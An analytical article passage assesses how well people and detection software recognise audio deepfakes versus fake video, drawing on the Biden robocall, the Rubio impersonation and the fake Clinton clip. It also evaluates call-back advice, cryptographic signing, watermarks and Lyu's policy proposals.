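Tuquero called DeepFake-o-meter's 69.7% the most accurate result of the four. That is fair for this recording, but the test shows little about how reliable the tool is. Carpenter had already confessed, so the recording was known to be fake, and the test included no genuine calls. A program that labelled every file fake would have scored highest. Tuquero also didn't name the detector that produced the score, although the site offers several.

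Like any DeepFake-o-meter score, 69.7% measures how closely the call resembles training examples, not the chance that it was fake. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how often real and fake calls get such a score and how common fakes are among the calls in question.

The share of calls that are fake can matter more than the quality of the detector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 call in 100 is fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real calls. Out of 1,000 calls, it flags 9 of the 10 fakes and 99 of the 990 real calls. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, or about 8%.

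If half the calls were fake, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The Biden robocall was closer to this second situation, because people had good reason to suspect it before anyone ran a detector. The White House denied that Biden had recorded the message, Sullivan said the callers had used her number without permission, and the message undercut a campaign to win votes for Biden. Given this evidence, even a modest detector score was useful support.

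Evidence of this kind should also limit the weight of a reassuring result, such as AI or Not's "likely human". If the circumstances already make a call 95% likely to be fake, and the detector in the example labels it real, the call is still 68% likely to be fake.

DeepFake-o-meter, Li and colleagues' platform, now has a warning that users should interpret its results "with caution and in appropriate context". V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Tuquero that he couldn't recommend any of the 14 publicly available audio detectors his group had tested.

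### Rubio and the Clinton recording

In summer 2025 someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal. Lyu's published remarks on the case are general, and there is no sign that Lyu heard the messages. "It's an arms race, and right now the generators are getting the upper hand," Lyu said, according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025). Benchmark results for new speech generators support that view, but the Rubio case illustrates it poorly because the hoaxes failed and one US official called them "not very sophisticated".

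In February 2026, Lyu analysed a clip that social media users were sharing as the testimony of a victim of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In the clip, a woman's voice accuses Bill and Hillary Clinton of abuse. Tuquero and Briceño (2026), in *This isn’t ‘newly leaked’ audio from an Epstein victim about the Clintons*, found no verified reports of any victim making such allegations and traced the clip to a website that often publishes misinformation.

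Lyu noted that the speaker went 13 seconds without an audible breath. Each sentence also cut abruptly to silence, without the fading voice and faint room sound of a genuine recording. Lyu had recommended listening for missing breaths and background noise two years earlier, in an interview about the Biden call for The Markup's *Deepfakes* (2024). Neither sign proves that a voice was cloned, since many people can talk for 13 seconds on one breath, and editing software can remove breaths and mute the gaps between sentences.

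In this case the tools' results mostly matched Lyu's conclusion. Four of the five DeepFake-o-meter detectors that Tuquero and Briceño used rated the clip as probably AI-generated, as did 67 of 83 algorithms at Northwestern. Those counts are weaker evidence than they appear if the detectors share training data. ElevenLabs' classifier, which had missed the attorney general's copy of the Biden call, rated it "very likely" that the company's software had produced this clip. The different result may be because this clip circulated online rather than by phone, which may have preserved more of the artifacts, but ElevenLabs may also have improved its classifier since 2024. One post attributed the voice to Virginia Giuffre, an Epstein victim who died in 2025. Tuquero and Briceño mention no comparison with recordings of Giuffre, so the clip is an audio deepfake but not necessarily a clone of her voice.

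## Is fake audio harder to detect than fake video, and what should people do about it?

Tests on people and on software do not show that fake audio is harder to detect than fake video. Siwei Lyu's argument that it is harder is strongest for live phone calls, which usually leave nothing to analyse. Lyu now trusts cryptographically signed media more than careful listening, but signing does little to protect an ordinary call. Hanging up and ringing the person back, which Lyu recommended in 2024, is still the better protection.

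### How Lyu's view changed

In 2019, Lyu said in Axios' *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late* that convincing voice imitation would probably arrive "in a couple years". This left a "rare opportunity" to develop detection alongside it. Axios concluded that defenders might keep up with fake audio, unlike fake video. The forecast was a little late, since the UK energy company fraud happened that same year.

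Lyu's testimony to Congress that September was mainly about video. The written statement (Lyu, 2019, in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*) defined deepfakes as three kinds of fake video. In Lyu's demonstration for the hearing, Representative Michael Waltz, a former Green Beret, seemed to cheer for the Navy's football team. According to the hearing record (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, 2020), Lyu's software generated the face, but the voice was an unaltered recording of another congressman, Don Beyer. Two months later, Lyu's statement to the New York State Senate (Lyu, 2019, in *Protecting Consumer Data and Privacy on Online Platforms*) included voices in the definition.

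In a 2022 podcast, Lyu disagreed with a host's suggestion that audio must be easier to fake than video, according to the transcript in Forcepoint's *Back from the Archives*. Lyu explained that human hearing is "particularly sensitive to artifacts", while people easily overlook a few wrong pixels. A casual listener who heard a clip once might still miss the faults. Lyu also said that the ear ignores small timing differences between echoes of the same voice, so software can look there for patterns that no listener would notice. Lyu said the group had developed a detection algorithm based on this idea in 2018, presumably the bispectral method it published the next year.

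By 2024 Lyu was arguing that audio is harder to check. In Tuquero's paraphrase, this is because audio is one-dimensional and fleeting, people rarely record calls, and fewer detection services exist for sound than for pictures. The Markup, also paraphrasing, added that people are usually better at seeing signs of a fake than at hearing them. This conflicts with what Lyu said in 2022. Better speech generators could explain why fake audio had become harder to notice, but not why people would now be better at seeing fakes than hearing them. The journalists may have simplified the point, since neither article quotes Lyu on it.

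Lyu's most recent full statement is the December 2025 article *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025). Lyu wrote that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". A few seconds of audio were now enough to make a clone with natural rhythm, emotion, pauses and breathing. Fake video had also lost the flicker and the warping around the eyes and jaw that once gave it away. Lyu no longer ranked one medium as harder to detect than the other, and expected the main defence against both to "shift away from human judgment".

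### Hearing a fake and seeing one

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the fake Biden robocall. They asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person. The median listener said yes for 83% of pairs of a real voice and its clone, 100% of pairs of real clips from one speaker, and 11% of pairs from two different but similar speakers. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

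In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners did even worse. They judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, which works out at 52% accuracy. However, Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the clips, so listeners couldn't use several of the cues that Lyu recommends.

Clones from a good commercial service are harder to recognise than synthetic speech in general. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found that listeners spotted 73% of speech deepfakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested 1,768 players of an online game on speech from 138 generators. The players caught 71% of the fakes overall but only 61% of those from commercial services.

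The players also accepted only 64% of the real clips, compared with 73% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of recorded speech. Lavan and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that convincing fakes in a test can make people doubt the real voices in it, even if their trust in recordings elsewhere hasn't changed. Their listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other clips were less convincing synthetic voices, but 62% of the time when the other clips were clones.

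In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) compared hearing with sight by presenting the same speeches in different forms. They used 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and told participants this proportion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the people they recruited and for a much larger group who found the experiment online.

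| Form of the speech | 501 recruited participants | 41,313 online visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57 | 43 |
| Silent video | 64 | 65 |
| Audio | 81 | 74 |
| Video with sound | 86 | 83 |

People did better with sound alone than with pictures alone, by 17 points in the first group and 9 in the second. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that people detect fake video better than fake audio. The result may not apply to strangers' voices, because most Americans know how Biden and Trump speak. The advantage of sound over pictures may also have shrunk as synthetic speech improved. In a later experiment with 302 people and updated videos, participants identified 83% of the fakes that used a voice actor but only 72% of those that used text-to-speech.

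Another study, *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), found little difference between the media. Participants with typical hearing caught 90% of clips in which only the sound was fake and 87% of clips in which both sound and picture were fake. But the clips with only fake sound still showed the real speaker, so participants could have noticed a mismatch between lips and words, which isn't possible on a phone call.

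Newer fake video can be about as hard to recognise as a good voice clone. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed people 18 real videos and 18 made with recent generators, including Google's Veo 3. Participants scored 60% on average. The videos included historical footage and natural scenes, so the task differed from deciding whether a particular person is really speaking. Müller and Choong also cite a review of 56 studies in which people did best on audio, at 62%, compared with 55.5% across all media.

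These results support a narrower version of Lyu's claim, that audio alone is harder to judge than video with sound because the listener has less to go on. Everyday calls are probably even harder to judge than the test clips, because participants knew that some clips might be fake, and Müller and Choong's players could replay a clip as often as they liked. Someone who answers the phone usually has no warning and hears each sentence once.

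### Detectors on both media

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detection software on material that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly on social media. They collected 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio from 88 websites. For each medium they ran three open-source detectors as published, then retrained them on 60% of the material and tested them on the rest. They also tested commercial products.

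| Detectors | Measure | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source, as published | Area under the curve (0.5 is guessing) | 0.50–0.63 | 0.43–0.58 |
| Best open-source, retrained | Accuracy | 75% | 86% |
| Best commercial | Accuracy | 78% | 89% |

As published, the open-source detectors performed poorly on both audio and video. After retraining, the best audio detector was 11 points more accurate than the best video detector, and the gap between the commercial products was the same. On its face, this suggests that fake audio is easier than fake video for software to detect.

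The comparison favours audio detectors, however, because of how Chandra and colleagues decided which clips were fake. They first looked for the original source or a published fact-check. If neither settled whether an audio clip was fake, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. A clone that evaded the detectors could therefore be left out of the test or even counted as real. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the commercial audio detectors.

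The video detectors also had a harder task in some respects. Many are designed for clips in which a face is fake throughout, but some of the videos had one fake face among real ones, or an altered object. However, background music, which a forger can easily add, lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio models by 18%. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that fake audio is easier for software to detect than fake video, but it also doesn't support the idea that it is harder.

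Lyu's remark about the shortage of tools is also dated. By December 2024, Chandra and colleagues could test eight commercial audio models and six for video. These came from companies that had partnered with their organisation, so they don't cover the whole market, and the public can't use many such products for free.

### A call leaves no file

Lyu's strongest claim is that audio is harder to obtain as evidence. A fake video on social media is a file anyone can download, replay and submit to a detector, but someone who receives a fake call may have only a memory of it. A voicemail is better evidence, though even the saved copies of the Biden robocall produced conflicting scores.

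This difficulty arises because the call is live, not because it is audio. An audio clip on social media is as easy to save as a video, and video calls, like phone calls, can end without leaving a recording. Müller and Choong mention a fraud that took $25 million through a deepfake video call. Lyu has since warned about live video too, saying in February 2026 that some simple tricks still expose such fakes but that people may soon need extra precautions to verify who is on a call, according to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Featured on Scripps News Discussing Real-Time Deepfakes*.

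Software that analyzes a call as it happens could close part of this gap. Barrington and colleagues point out that most forensic methods work after the event, and that a program monitoring every conversation would raise serious privacy concerns. It would also need to be extremely accurate, to avoid frequent false alarms and to keep people from trusting the fakes it missed.

### Which listening cues still work?

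In 2024 Lyu advised people to listen for missing or irregular breaths, odd pauses and intonation, a lack of background noise, and inconsistent room acoustics. In a 2025 article he withdrew much of this advice because voice clones now reproduce pauses and breathing.

Barrington and colleagues asked their listeners what they had relied on to judge whether a voice was real. The most accurate fifth mentioned inflection most and paid more attention than the others to the pace of speech. The least accurate fifth mentioned breathing as often as inflection. Listeners often mentioned background noise, but its level did not significantly affect their accuracy. The researchers recommend ignoring background noise on the phone, where it varies too much to be informative.

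Such sounds still influence people. The six clips that every listener identified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". A forger may make a clone more persuasive by adding the same sounds, so audible breathing is no longer a reason to trust a recording. A long stretch without a breath is still suspicious, as in the fake Clinton recording.

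A longer conversation may help people detect a fake voice. Barrington and colleagues played a new set of clips to 30 more people. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted sentences, 77% for spontaneous answers and 83% for clips that combined the two. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. The evidence is preliminary, because the group was small and the spontaneous clips also tended to be longer. The advice may also fail against voice conversion, because a human scammer using it can answer spontaneously.

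Practice makes people only slightly better at spotting fake audio. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, compared with 71% for those who had played more than 15, even though the game revealed the answer after every clip. Some of that gain may have come from better players playing longer. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but didn't improve their judgments.

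Calling back lets people check who is calling without having to judge the voice, because a scammer with a perfect clone still can't answer a relative's own phone. The Markup reported Lyu's advice that if a caller claiming to be a relative sounds a little off, people should hang up and call that relative. They should use a number they already have, because the number on the screen may be false, as it was in the Biden robocall. It is also safer to call back whenever a caller asks for money or passwords, even if the voice sounds right, because it may be a good clone.

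Calling back has limits. The relative may not answer, and a scammer will usually insist that there is no time. It also does little against a robocall that sounds like a politician, because most voters can't ring the politician to check. For that case, Lyu suggested researching the claim, for instance by checking the voting rules. The case for calling back rests on reasoning, because none of the listening experiments measured how often people do it under pressure or how much fraud it prevents.

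### Can a signature protect a phone call?

Lyu's 2025 article recommends media "signed cryptographically" and tools that follow the specifications of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Signing gives a file provenance, or evidence of where it came from and how it was changed. A recording device calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

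As Hany Farid told the 2019 House hearing, such methods can show that a recording is real but not that one is fake. Most genuine recordings have no signature, so its absence proves little. A signature also can't show that a human spoke, because a signing device would validly sign a recording of a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker.

Signing is most useful for recordings that people publish. A campaign could sign its candidate's speeches, and a newsroom could check that a clip matched the original. A signature made at the time of recording would also make it harder for people to dismiss real recordings as deepfakes, which Farid predicted at the hearing they would do.

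An ordinary phone call doesn't have a signed file for the listener to check. The network compresses the voice and often converts it between formats, so the data that arrives isn't exactly what left the caller's phone. Signing calls would require phones and networks that could carry and verify signatures throughout. Even then, a signature might prove only which phone or account placed the call. That would help against a stranger posing as a relative, but not against someone using a stolen phone.

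Watermarks take the opposite approach by marking synthetic speech. A generator adds an inaudible signal that software on the receiving phone checks for. Lyu told the House hearing that watermarks and signed records could work together. Barrington and colleagues see the same promise but note that scammers would move to services that don't add watermarks. The mark would also have to survive telephone compression.

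The other half of Lyu's proposed defence is forensic software, including his lab's DeepFake-o-meter. It can help with a voicemail or an online clip, though detectors make errors on audio from unfamiliar generators, and it can't examine a call that nobody recorded.

### Lyu's proposals to lawmakers

At the 2019 House hearing, Lyu asked for more civilian research funding, ethics training for researchers and controls on the release of code that others could misuse. Such controls would have done little to stop the Biden robocall, because its maker used a commercial website.

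Lyu's later proposals to the New York State Assembly put more responsibility on companies. In September 2024, Lyu told two Assembly committees that scammers were using AI-generated voices to authorise fraudulent transfers (Nealon, 2024, *Lyu calls for regulations for generative AI*). Lyu wanted AI companies to add safeguards and ways to verify content, social media companies to detect and label deepfakes, and courts to hold the makers of harmful fakes accountable. Social media labels would not help someone who receives a fake phone call, but safeguards at a voice-cloning service could prevent the clone from being made.

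In October 2025 Lyu returned to the Assembly with proposals about personal data, including voice recordings. According to Nealon (2025), in *Lyu urges protections against AI scams in Assembly testimony*, Lyu recommended that:

- companies disclose what data they collect, how they use it and who receives it;
- rules limit collection to what is strictly necessary;
- the state create rules for independent audits of AI systems;
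- developers provide reliable detection tools and ways to remove people's data from AI models;
- the state invest in public education, especially for teenagers and older adults.

Limits on data collection could keep private recordings, such as customer service calls, away from criminals. They would offer less protection to anyone who has spoken in public, because a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. For the 2019 demonstration, Lyu's team searched YouTube for about 30 minutes before finding a suitable video of Waltz. Removing a person's data from a model wouldn't stop cloning, since a user can supply a new sample of the voice. Audits could help more if they checked whether cloning services obtain the speaker's consent, but Nealon doesn't mention such a requirement.

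Teaching the public to spot fake voices is unlikely to achieve much, because practice helped so little in the experiments. Barrington and colleagues also found no significant effect of age on listeners' ability to recognise clones, so older adults don't obviously need special training in listening. People of all ages would probably gain more from rehearsing how to hang up, find a known number and call back when a familiar voice asks for money.
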